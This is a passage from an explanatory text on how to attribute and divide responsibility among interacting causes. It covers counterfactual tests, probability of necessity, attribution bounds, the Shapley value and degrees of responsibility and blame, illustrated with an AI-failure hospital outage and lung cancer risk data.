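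In Wright's effluent example, two firms discharge 15 and 13 units into a river, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The firm that discharged 15 passes the but-for test, since 13 units would have been harmless. Halpern says that whether the firm that discharged 13 is a cause under the 2005 definition depends on what the other firm could have done. If the other firm could only have discharged 15 units or none, the 13 units would have made no difference in either case. If it could have discharged 4 units, the 13 would have raised a harmless amount to a harmful one. Halpern thinks the NESS test has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the model allows a discharge of 4 units.

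More examples may not settle which definition of causation is best. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) describes dozens of variants, adds twelve of his own, and argues that checking definitions against intuitions about examples cannot by itself produce a consensus.

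The disagreement matters less in practice than this suggests. Halpern proves that a but-for cause counts as a cause under every version of his definition, and Beckers shows the same for NESS, so an investigator can usually stop once a candidate passes the but-for test. If the candidate fails and the harm seems to have had more causes than it needed, the investigator should write down the model, apply NESS or the 2015 version, and state which test produced the result.

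### When nobody knows what would have happened

These tests assume that the investigator knows what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can't know that about a patient who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. What the doctor may have is the risk in groups of similar people. Luo and colleagues take these figures from Hilt and colleagues (1986), and two of them differ by a hundredth of a percentage point from the version used earlier:

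| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoking | 0.95% | 4.51% |

The *probability of necessity* is the probability that a harm which did occur would not have occurred without a given cause. It applies the but-for test to a case where the answer is uncertain. Imagine 100,000 people with both exposures, of whom 4,510 develop lung cancer. If none of them had smoked, 670 would have developed it from asbestos and background causes. Smoking was therefore necessary for the other 3,840 cancers, and for a patient chosen at random from the 4,510 the probability of necessity is

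(4.51 − 0.67) / 4.51 = 85%.

If none of them had worked with asbestos, 950 would have developed cancer, so the probability of necessity for asbestos is

(4.51 − 0.95) / 4.51 = 79%.

On the same assumptions, a probability above 50% means that the exposure more than doubled the risk, a threshold that some courts use.

The calculation assumes *no confounding*, which means that the four groups would have had the same risks if they had had the same exposures. Suppose the smokers who worked with asbestos also had the dustiest jobs, so that 1.5% of them would have developed cancer without smoking, instead of 0.67%. The probability of necessity for smoking would then be 67%. Randomised experiments rule out this kind of error, but nobody assigns people to smoke or work with asbestos at random, so researchers have to compare people who are alike in other measured respects and hope they have measured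 the important ones.

The calculation also assumes *no protective effect*, meaning that neither exposure saves anybody from lung cancer. Luo and colleagues say that the data support this, because the risk rises with each exposure. But a rising risk shows only that each exposure does more harm than good on average. If smoking had protected 100 of the 670 people who would otherwise have developed cancer from asbestos and background causes, it must have been necessary for 3,940 of the observed cancers. Without the assumption, and provided there is no confounding, the probability could be anywhere from 85% to 100% for smoking and from 79% to 100% for asbestos.

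Even if both assumptions hold, the figures are averages. The patients behind them differ in what would have saved them, and Luo and colleagues derive limits on how common each type can be:

| Type of patient | What would have prevented the cancer | Proportion of the 4,510 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | Removing either exposure | 67–79% |
| Needed only smoking | Removing smoking | 6–18% |
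| Needed only asbestos | Removing asbestos | 0–12% |
| Either exposure was enough | Removing both exposures | 0–12% |
| Would have developed cancer anyway | Removing neither would have helped | 3% |

The ranges arise because different mixtures of patients could produce the same four risks. Even with samples large enough to measure those risks perfectly, the mixture would remain uncertain.

Patients for whom either exposure was enough are like the house with two fires. Neither exposure passes the but-for test for them, although both could be causes under NESS. The probability of necessity can therefore be lower than the probability that an exposure was a cause. Either exposure might have been enough in as many as one in eight of these cancers, and counting those patients would raise the figure for smoking from 85% to as much as 97%.

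The probabilities for smoking and asbestos add up to 164%. Like the differences of 100 and 90 in the outage example, they overlap and are not shares. With other risks, the total could be well below 100%, because patients for whom either exposure alone was enough count towards neither figure. Scaling the two figures down to total 100%, with 52% for smoking and 48% for asbestos, would leave nothing for the patients who would have developed cancer anyway, and would divide the cancers that needed both exposures without a reason for that division.

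## Why interacting causes have no single correct share

Even though we know what would have happened in the outage example with either cause alone or with neither, we can't use the savings from removing each cause as shares of the loss of 100. Those savings are 100 and 90, which add up to 190 because they count the interaction twice.

To avoid counting anything twice, we can start with neither cause, introduce them one at a time, and assign to each the loss it adds:

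| Order of introduction | AI failure adds | Weak backups add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure first | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Weak backups first | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both rows add up correctly, but they assign the entire interaction to different causes. We can't choose between them by the order of events, because a fragility exists before its trigger. A rule based on order would always assign the interaction to the trigger, however badly the hospital had neglected its backups.

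Introducing a cause first measures the effect it would have alone, while introducing it last measures how much it adds to the other cause's effect. Both are reasonable measures of its contribution, but they agree only if the causes are additive, with no interaction between them.

Other splits fit the four numbers equally well. The AI failure could get its separate 10 plus any part of the remaining 90, and the weak backups would get the rest. More evidence would not help, because a thousand identical outages would produce the same four numbers. A doctor who does not know which patients needed both smoking and asbestos to develop lung cancer has a different problem. Even if a patient certainly needed both, no medical test could show that smoking supplied 60% of the cancer.

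### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974; reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) gives the best-known illustration. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. Counting no longer works if the men divide the job, so that one prepares mortar and the other builds with it. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would then be an absurd way to decide how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

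Lewontin distinguished this problem from choosing between alternative causes, which is a question with an answer. A doctor may be able to find out whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes with small effects. A hospital can find out whether a flood or years of neglect ruined its backups. He thought the old dispute over nature and nurture arose because people treated two causes that always work together as if they were alternatives.

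Scientists who still wanted a number turned to *analysis of variance*, a statistical technique that divides up the differences between members of a population. They ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that they have replaced the original question with another one "almost without noticing it".

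The questions can differ greatly. Suppose that two regions contain many hospitals, each with the same four possible losses as in the outage example. AI failures are as likely at hospitals with sound backups as at those with weak ones.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that had an AI failure | 50% | 90% |
| Hospitals with weak backups | 90% | 50% |
| Variation in losses attributed to AI failures | 85.0% | 13.0% |
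| Variation attributed to weak backups | 7.5% | 78.3% |
| Variation attributed to their interaction | 7.5% | 8.7% |

A northern hospital and a southern hospital that each lost 100 had exactly the same accident. The percentages differ because of what happened at other hospitals. Weak backups explain little of the variation in the north because nearly every hospital there has them.

Repairing every weak backup in the north would reduce the average loss from 45.5 to 5, so it would be a mistake to take the 7.5% to mean that backups hardly mattered. Lewontin complains that people make the same mistake about *heritability*, the proportion of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic variation. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely when the environment changes. Otherwise, he says, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism.

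Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If every northern hospital let its backups become weak, backups would no longer vary, but the variance of losses would rise from 2,435 to 2,500. Lewontin criticises the psychologist Arthur Jensen for describing genetic variance as the amount that would remain if everyone had the same environment, because that amount depends on which environment everyone gets.

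Lewontin would rather study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome that each genotype produces in each environment. The four losses in the outage example form such a table. An investigator can use them to predict what any repair would achieve in the north or the south, without assigning anyone a share.

### Contribution and difference made

The philosopher Elliott Sober agreed that analysis of variance cannot divide responsibility among the causes of a single case, but he did not think interaction was the whole reason. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), he separated how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) discusses an example from Sober in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot contributed everything to the death but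 made no difference to whether Moriarty died.

For Sober, how much a cause contributed depends only on what happened in the case itself, whereas analysis of variance also depends on everyone else in the population. He illustrates this with the height of a woman called Jane, who could belong to either of two populations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good diet adds 10 cm to anyone's height, whatever their genes, and that a certain set of genes adds 10 cm, whatever the diet. Jane has both, and her height has the same causes whichever of two towns she lives in. In a town where everyone eats well but people have different genes, analysis of variance attributes all the variation in height to genes. In a town where everyone has Jane's genes but people eat differently, it attributes all the variation to diet.

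Genes and diet do not interact in this example, so interaction can't be why we can't divide Jane's height between them. Sober argues that we can divide a single effect only if its causes contribute in a *common currency*. Gravity and electricity both exert forces on a charged particle, so a physicist can measure both in the same unit and say which contributed more. Genes and food have no such unit. A particle with no forces on it has an acceleration of zero, whereas a person with no genes or no food would not have a height at all.

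Additivity is therefore not sufficient for dividing a single case, and Sober argued that it is not necessary either. Suppose two bricklayers would each lay 200 bricks a day alone, but they race each other when they work together, and one lays 300 while the other lays 260. Their joint output is 560 instead of 400, so their efforts interact. We can still count the bricks each man laid, but we can't divide the extra 160 according to whose presence was responsible for them, because neither man would have raced alone.

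Sober's argument qualifies in two ways the common summary that we can divide the effects of additive causes but not those of interacting causes. First, additive causes have definite shares only of the difference from a stated comparison case. Jane's diet accounts for 10 cm of the 20 cm by which she is taller than someone with neither advantage, not for half her height. In the earlier example of an AI failure and a burst pipe, the loss in the comparison case was 0, so shares of the difference were also shares of the whole loss.

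Second, records can sometimes show how much each of two interacting causes contributed, but an investigator has to check that they measure contributions to the harm itself. In Wright's effluent example, we know how much each firm discharged, but those amounts divide only the effluent between the firms, not the injury. The harm from the outage can be measured in hours of lost service, but the log couldn't be used to divide the 90 disputed hours between the two causes, because it would show for each hour that the AI system was down and the backups were not working.

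Lawyers, too, can mean different things when they compare causes. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines the several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another.

### A measure that does not produce shares

Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as *the* way science apportions causal responsibility" and that different sciences understand the task differently. Northcott disagrees and proposes one measure for all of them. The strength of a cause is the amount of the effect with the cause, minus the amount with a specified alternative in its place, while the background conditions stay as they were:

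strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W).

Here E is the amount of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative level and W is the background. This formula accounts for both intuitions about Holmes. His shot has a strength of 1 − 0 = 1 death if the alternative is that nobody shoots, but 1 − 1 = 0 if the alternative is that Watson shoots.

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) applies the measure to invented data on plants. A genetically modified plant grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser and 55 with average fertiliser, while a normal breed grows to 80 with the expensive fertiliser. For the 85-unit plant, the expensive fertiliser therefore has a strength of 30 relative to the average fertiliser, and the modified breed has a strength of 5 relative to the normal breed.

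Across the whole crop, analysis of variance also gives fertiliser a higher score than breed, 5,400 against 150. But a farmer can't rely on that ranking when deciding what to buy. Suppose the farmer starts with each of three fertilisers on a third of the crop and each of three breeds making up a third of it. Increasing the expensive fertiliser to half the plants raises the average height by 7.5, while increasing the modified breed to two thirds of the crop raises it by 2.5. But if the options are to increase the expensive fertiliser to only 40% of the plants, which adds 3, or to plant only the modified breed, which adds 5, breed is the better investment. The initial crop and its analysis of variance are the same in both cases.

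Northcott uses these examples to argue that we can assign responsibility to genes and environment in a single case once we have chosen the alternatives to compare them with, though no single choice is correct for every purpose. Many people believe such assignments make no sense, he thinks, because they imagine a plant with no genes and a plant with no environment. Neither plant would grow, so on his measure each factor is responsible for the full height.

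That explanation also shows the limits of Northcott's proposal, because his numbers don't have to add up to the whole. If genes and environment are each responsible for 85 units of an 85-unit plant, the total is 170. Applied to the outage, the measure gives 100 for the AI failure and 90 for the weak backups, as the earlier comparison did. These numbers usefully measure how much difference each cause made, but they are not shares, and calling them an "apportionment" can mislead. So Northcott is right that we can measure the importance of a cause in one case, and Lewontin is right that we cannot divide the effect between interacting causes.

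The statistician Qingyuan Zhao treats variation in a similar way in a talk, *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA* (2026). He imagines replacing one factor with an independent draw from the population while leaving the others alone, and measures how much the outcome would vary. Each factor's score therefore includes its interactions with the others. For the northern hospitals, AI failures score 92.5% and weak backups 15.0%. These add up to 107.5% because the 7.5% that belongs to both is counted twice. Zhao reports such overlap separately instead of dividing it between the factors.

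Zhao's method also detects causes that the usual measures of heritability miss. Suppose a gene raises a trait in half of all environments and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. People with and without the gene have the same average, so the usual heritability is zero, but Zhao's measure is above zero because the gene affects everyone who has it.

### Shares on different scales

Because the size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement, so does the room for disagreement about shares. In Luo and colleagues' table, the risk of lung cancer with both exposures is 4.51%. If the separate effects simply added, the joint risk would be

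0.67 (asbestos alone) + 0.95 (smoking alone) − 0.12 (neither) = 1.50%.

If they multiplied, it would be

(0.67 × 0.95) / 0.12 = 5.30%.

The actual risk is three times the additive prediction but about 15% below the multiplicative one. In percentage points, the interaction to divide is therefore large and positive, at 3.01 points. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is small and negative.

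On a logarithmic scale, the order of the calculation makes little difference to the shares. Smoking accounts for 57% of the increase in the logarithm of the risk if it comes first and 53% if it comes second, and asbestos accounts for the rest. But the harm to be apportioned is the cancers themselves. Among 100,000 people with both exposures, the additive prediction is 1,500 cancers and the actual number is 4,510. Most of the additional 3,010 people would have been healthy without one of the exposures, and changing the scale does not tell us how to divide responsibility for their cancers.

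The choice of outcome can have the opposite effect and leave all of the harm in dispute. If we measure hours of lost service, at least the first 10 are due to the AI failure. But only the longer outage makes the pharmacy miss doses, so if we measure missed doses, neither cause does any harm alone and every missed dose needed both.

### Attribution bounds

Even if no single share is correct, an investigator can report which shares are defensible. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) sets out a way to do this for two causes. The method divides their combined effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with neither cause. Each cause must receive all of the effect it has alone, and any effect the two produce only jointly can go to either cause or be split between them.

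*Attribution bounds* are the smallest and largest amounts that such divisions assign to a cause. In the outage example, the bounds are 10 and 100 for the AI failure, and 0 and 90 for the weak backups. If one cause receives its maximum, the other receives its minimum. The weak backups cannot defensibly receive the full 100, because sound backups would not have prevented the first 10.

For the lung cancer figures, the combined effect is 4.51 − 0.12 = 4.39 percentage points:

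| | Effect alone | Effect alone plus interaction | Bounds as a share of 4.39 | Bounds as a share of 4.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.83 | 3.84 | 19–87% | 18–85% |
| Asbestos | 0.55 | 3.56 | 13–81% | 12–79% |

The column for 4.39 follows Weitze's definition. The other column divides the whole risk, so it also gives the background causes a share of 2.7%. In both columns, a lawyer could call smoking a minor cause or the main one and support either claim with a defensible division of the same data.

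Weitze also derives his definition from four requirements. The division must stay consistent when someone changes the units from dollars to cents or adds two kinds of loss. A cause with no effect must receive nothing. A cause that only ever increases the outcome, alone or in combination, must not receive a negative amount. If one cause can either bring about or prevent the other, the rule must treat both influences symmetrically. He proves that a division meets all four requirements only if it has the form he describes, with the same rule for splitting the joint effects in every case.

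The requirements exclude some popular methods. Advertisers often use "last-touch attribution", which gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if it had no effect because an earlier one had already persuaded the customer. Blaming an outage on the last event before it would have the same defect.

The requirement of consistency when adding losses is more open to dispute, because it excludes a rule that many people would find fair, which is to split the interaction in proportion to each cause's separate effect. In practice, excluding that rule makes little difference to the bounds, because the amounts the rule assigns fall within them as long as neither cause reduces losses by itself.

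Overdetermined harms also fit the definition. If either of two faulty updates would have caused the full loss of 100 on its own, their separate effects add up to 200, so the interaction is −100. Each update's share can then be anything from 0 to 100, depending on how the interaction is divided.

#### When one cause brings about the other

Weitze's two causes occur in sequence, and the earlier one may affect whether the later one happens. This can make their shares ambiguous even when the causes don't interact. In the earlier example, an AI failure causes a loss of 10 and a burst pipe at an unrelated clinic causes a loss of 15. The losses are additive, and if the two events have nothing to do with each other, their shares are definite. But if the AI system also controls the clinic's heating, and the pipe froze because the system failed, the total is still 25, but the loss of 15 could be assigned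 to the AI failure, which led to the burst pipe, or to the pipe, which did the damage. The AI failure's share could then be anywhere from 10 to 25, and the pipe's from 0 to 15.

Before reporting definite shares, an investigator therefore needs to check whether the causes interact and whether one brought about the other. The second check matters for extinctions, where one introduced animal can create the habitat that another exploits.

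#### What narrow bounds mean

Weitze tests his method on two published experiments. In one, participants read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants. The researchers then measured the participants' anxiety and their hostility to immigrants. The choice of story and the participants' anxiety together raised hostility by 0.45 standard deviations. Weitze's bounds for the story's share run from 0.037, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, to 0.156, which is. A researcher could therefore make the story seem important or unimportant by choosing a different method. But the bounds for anxiety run from 0.295 to 0.413, so anxiety matters under every defensible division.

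The other experiment gave growth-stunted toddlers in Jamaica a nutritional supplement, psychological and social stimulation, both, or neither. Researchers compared their earnings decades later. The bounds for stimulation are narrow, from 0.172 to 0.178 on a logarithmic scale of earnings, because the estimated interaction was close to zero and random assignment ensured that neither treatment affected who received the other.

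Estimates can be imprecise even when the attribution bounds are narrow. The combined effect in the Jamaican experiment was 0.119 and not statistically significant. An investigator should report both attribution bounds, which show how much the answer depends on the choice of division, and confidence intervals, which show how much it might change with another sample.

The bounds also describe averages, which can hide ambiguity in individual cases. Suppose 100 patients have two exposures and all fall ill. Fifty needed both exposures to fall ill, and either one was enough for the other fifty. Either exposure alone would have made 50 of the 100 ill, so the two average effects add up to the combined effect, and the bounds give each exposure exactly half. Yet for any individual patient, each exposure's share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Half fairly describes the group average, but a court deciding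 one patient's claim could not treat it as a fact about that patient.

### Deciding without shares

People often want shares because they have to decide what to fix. Weitze argues that anyone who can describe the decision fully should work out the best option directly, since one option may be best even when the bounds on each cause's share are wide.

Suppose the AI failure will certainly happen unless the vendor spends 40 on testing, and the hospital could repair its weak backups for 15. In the same units as the losses, the options are:

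| Action | Cost of action | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test the AI system | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Repair the backups | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Do both | 55 | 0 | 55 |

If the aim is to minimise the total, repairing the backups is the best choice, whether we assign the weak backups 90 of the loss or none of it. If the cost of testing fell to 20, testing would become the best choice, even though the four losses and the attribution bounds would not change.

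Weitze sees attribution bounds mainly as a way to communicate. They suit cases where nobody yet knows what decision the result will inform, where something prevents people from carrying out the best plan, or where the audience is too varied for one analysis. They are less useful to a hospital and a vendor who must split a bill, because the vendor can't work out how much to pay from a range of 10 to 100.

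## Choosing a rule for dividing a joint effect

A hospital and a vendor splitting a bill each need a single figure, and so does an insurer closing a claim. To get one, they must choose a rule for dividing the interaction, the 90 units of loss that occurred only because the AI failed and the backups were weak. Several rules are in use, and each misleads in a different kind of case.

### Three simple rules

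An *equal split* divides the whole loss by the number of causes, so the AI failure and the weak backups get 50 each. It requires measuring only the total loss, so it is attractive when nobody kept records or the causes are interchangeable. *Causality and Association* (2007), a paper on statistics and the law, mentions an Australian decision, *E M Baldwin & Son v Plane*, that approved equal shares between wrongdoers, but it also reports that courts have taken the view that shares need not be equal. The rule misleads when one cause did little. If the AI failure would have caused a loss of 90 even with sound backups, the weak backups added only 10, but an equal split would still assign 50 to the hospital.

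If the last cause gets all the blame for the joint effect, the AI failure gets the full 100, because the backups were already weak when it happened. This rule is easy to apply because it requires only the order of events. But it would attribute a patient's cancer entirely to asbestos if they started smoking at 18 and working with asbestos at 45, and entirely to smoking if they had started the job first.

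A third rule divides the loss *in proportion to separate effects*. Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk of lung cancer and asbestos alone adds 0.55, so smoking gets 60% of the joint effect and asbestos 40%. This assumes that a cause's separate effect indicates its contribution to the joint effect. *Causality and Association* calls it tempting to look for such a formula for asbestos and tobacco, but insists that a suitable biological model of how the exposures interact must come first. For the outage, the separate effects are 10 and 0, so the weak backups get nothing. The rule always assigns nothing to a weakness that is harmless until something else goes wrong. It is also sensitive to small changes in the separate effects. If weak backups cost 1 unit a year in call-outs even when the AI system works, and the joint loss stays at 100, their share rises from 0 to about 9.

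Another rule is to divide blame in proportion to the but-for differences of 100 and 90, which gives 53% and 47%. This works for the outage, but not for two faulty updates that were each enough to stop the system, because both differences are then 0.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* gives each cause the loss it adds, averaged over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes its original purpose as fairly dividing a financial surplus among the producers who jointly created it. Economists later used it to divide the cost of shared resources, and lawyers and computer scientists have since used it to divide harm.

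For a cause i among n causes, the formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ L(S and i) − L(S) ].

Here S is any group of the other causes, including the empty group, |S| is the number of causes in S, and L(S) is the loss if only those causes are present. The factorial k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the causes in which exactly the causes in S come before cause i. The second bracket is the loss that i adds to S. The sum is over every such group S.

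With two causes, each of the two possible orders has a weight of one half:

AI failure: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 55

Weak backups: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 10) = 45

The AI failure gets the 10 it would have caused alone and half of the interaction, and the weak backups get the other half.

| Rule | Outage: AI failure / weak backups | Missed doses: AI failure / weak backups | Two faulty updates at once | Lung cancer: smoking / asbestos |
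|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Last cause pays | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | No answer | 0 / 100 if asbestos came later |
| Proportional to separate effects | 100 / 0 | No answer | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
| Proportional to but-for differences | 53 / 47 | 50 / 50 | No answer | 52 / 48 |
| Shapley value | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 53 / 47 |

All figures are percentages, and those for lung cancer divide the 4.39 points by which the risk with both exposures exceeds the risk with neither. The Shapley value always gives an answer. Its shares are close to half in every column, which is easy to misread, because most of the harm in these examples is interaction and the rule splits interaction equally whatever the causes are. Of the 2.34 points it assigns to smoking, only 0.83 is the measured effect of smoking alone, and the other 1.51 comes from the rule's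 equal split of the interaction.

#### Where the fairness judgment enters

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division meets a short list of reasonable requirements, or axioms. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use three, relying on a proof by H. Peyton Young from 1985:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole.
- *Symmetry*: swapping the names of the causes changes nothing except whose share is whose.
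- *Strong monotonicity*: if a cause adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share in the first case is at least as large.

The outage example illustrates the proof for two causes. A second, hypothetical hospital loses nothing from an AI failure alone, nothing from weak backups alone, and 90 from both. Swapping the names of its two causes leaves its losses unchanged, so by symmetry they have equal shares, and by efficiency each share is 45. Weak backups add the same amounts in both hospitals, 0 without an AI failure and 90 with one. By strong monotonicity, their share must be the same in both, so it is also 45 in the outage example, which leaves 55 for the AI failure.

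The judgment about fairness comes in when we assume symmetry. Nobody thinks a cause's share should depend on its name, but that principle leads to an equal split only because the losses are the only facts in the model. If the vendor took every known precaution and the hospital ignored ten warnings, the two causes are no longer interchangeable, and someone who still divides the 90 equally has decided that those facts don't count.

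Weitze disputes the equal weighting. He accepts the Shapley value as one defensible division, but argues that any weighted average of the orders could be a meaningful summary and that unequal weights suit cases where there is a reason to favour one order. The hospital's backups were weak for years before it installed the AI system, so an investigator might give 80% of the weight to the order in which weak backups come first. The investigator would then assign 82 to the AI failure and 18 to the backups.

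Others adjust the weights for conduct. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, the economists Dehez and Ferey (2013) divide damage according to causation and degree of misconduct. They call a division acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that weighted Shapley values produce exactly the acceptable divisions. In the outage, the hospital could object to paying more than 90, since sound backups would have saved no more than that. If a court thought the hospital's neglect twice as serious as the vendor's lapse, the hospital would pay 60 of the 90 and the vendor 30, bringing the vendor's total to 40. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) match this arithmetic to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, which apportions first by causation and then by responsibility.

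The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's moral responsibility cannot always be divided among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and not in measurable amounts from each ingredient. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency axiom. His objection is a good reason not to describe the 45 as something the weak backups did, but it is less useful to people who have already agreed to split a bill.

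#### Counting the causes

The Shapley value also depends on how finely the investigator divides the causes. Suppose the backups were weak because nobody had replaced the old disks or tested them, and either precaution would have kept the loss at 10. The facts of the outage are the same, but there are now three causes and six orders. The AI failure adds 10 in the four orders where at least one other cause comes after it, and 100 in the two where it comes last. Its share is (4 × 10 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 40. The old disks and the missing tests get 30 each.

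The vendor has cut its own share from 55 to 40 by listing the hospital's failings separately. The hospital could respond by listing the vendor's coding error and its failure to review the code as separate causes. The axioms can't settle who is right, because they apply only after someone has drawn up the list of causes. Grouping causes by the party that controlled them at least prevents anyone from gaining by subdividing, and it suits a bill that two parties will pay.

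For similar reasons, investigators shouldn't compare Shapley shares from different investigations. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value to score the players in a formal model. It says the score measures each player's responsibility relative to the others in the same model and isn't intended for comparisons across models.

Investigators face a further choice when one cause brings about another. In the earlier example, an AI failure cost 10 directly and also shut off a clinic's heating, which made a pipe freeze and burst, costing another 15. Weitze distinguishes two Shapley values for such cases. If removing the AI failure leaves the burst pipe in place, the shares are 10 for the AI failure and 15 for the pipe. If removing the AI failure also prevents the burst, the shares are 17.5 for the AI failure and 7.5 for the pipe. Both calculations average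 over the same two orders, so readers can't tell which shares are meant if an investigator writes only "we used the Shapley value".

### Degree of responsibility

The but-for test treats the 20 people who pushed the bus as if none of them mattered, while the NESS test counts each of them as fully a cause. Neither result reflects how much slack there was. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a score that does. Their *degree of responsibility* is

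1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. Something that isn't a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition scores 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every supporter is already decisive and scores 1. The bus needed 13 people to move it and 20 pushed, so seven others would have to stop before Anna's push became decisive, and she scores 1/8.

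| Case | Degree of responsibility, each | Total | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people push, 13 needed | 1/8 | 2.5 | 1/20 |
| 11–0 vote, each supporter | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote, each supporter | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Two faulty updates, either enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two rocks, both needed to break a bottle | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| AI failure and weak backups, loss of 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

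The scores are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 1. If twenty people each paid an eighth of the price of the bus, together they would pay two and a half times its price. In the outage, both causes score 1, for a total of 2, because the loss of 100 already depended on each of them.

The Shapley value gives each of two causes a half, whether both were needed or either was enough. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, giving each cause 1 when both were needed and 1/2 when either was enough. But it gives 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern admit that a winning voter in the larger election may reasonably feel less responsible, and suggest using the Shapley value to tell the two cases apart. They also say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the degree of responsibility.

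The score depends on the model, as does the definition of causation it builds on. Take the faulty update A that stopped the AI system at 9.00, followed by faulty update B at 9.05. If we can hold fixed in the model that B never stopped a running system, A is decisive without any further change and scores 1. If we object that B would certainly have stopped a running system, we have to imagine instead that nobody sent B, and this one change lowers A's score to 1/2.

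People seem to judge responsibility roughly this way. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which the score matched people's allocations of responsibility qualitatively, but not in the exact fractions. The score may be more useful to engineers than to anyone dividing a bill, since, as Chockler and Halpern point out, it measures fault tolerance. If a hospital has three independent systems that can each keep a service running, each scores 1/3 for the service staying up, and the hospital can lose any two. If a component scores 1, nothing else will cover its failure.

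### Degree of blame

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing the facts, but people have to act before they know them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*. It is the action's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Because none of them knows which rifle has the live bullets, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

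Suppose an engineer at the vendor releases an update, believing there is a 1 in 50 chance that it will stop the AI system and an even chance that the hospital's backups are weak. The release would be decisive for a long outage only if both were true, so her degree of blame is 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100. If she had read the test report on her desk, she would have put the chance of stopping the system at 1 in 2, and her degree of blame would be 1/4. The definition doesn't specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what he believed and high given what he should have known, and they expect a lawyer to argue for using what he should have known.

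A third option is to assign blame using what people know after the harm. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises the chance that his neighbour Glenn will catch a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before Glenn gets ill, the spraying costs him an expected $30. Once he has a cold, the chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, or $100 of the $300. This is the probability of necessity from the earlier section, (30 − 20) / 30.

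A measure of blame based on each person's beliefs can excuse everyone in a group. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where overfishing by any ten will wipe out the stock. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he correctly believes that his own restraint would save nothing. Together they destroy the fishery, yet each scores close to 0 on an earlier measure of individual blameworthiness that Halpern helped develop.

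Friedenberg and Halpern instead start with the group, asking how far its members could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating. They reduce that amount according to how burdensome coordination would have been, then use the Shapley value to divide the resulting blame among the members. The fishermen would share a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on fines, but little if they had no common language.

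In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. A member for whom changing her vote would have cost 2,000 gets 0.073 of the group's total blame of 0.390. Another with the same beliefs but a cost of 500 gets 0.120. Each figure is calculated from that member's own view of the situation, so adding different members' figures would be a mistake.

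### A rule for each type of patient

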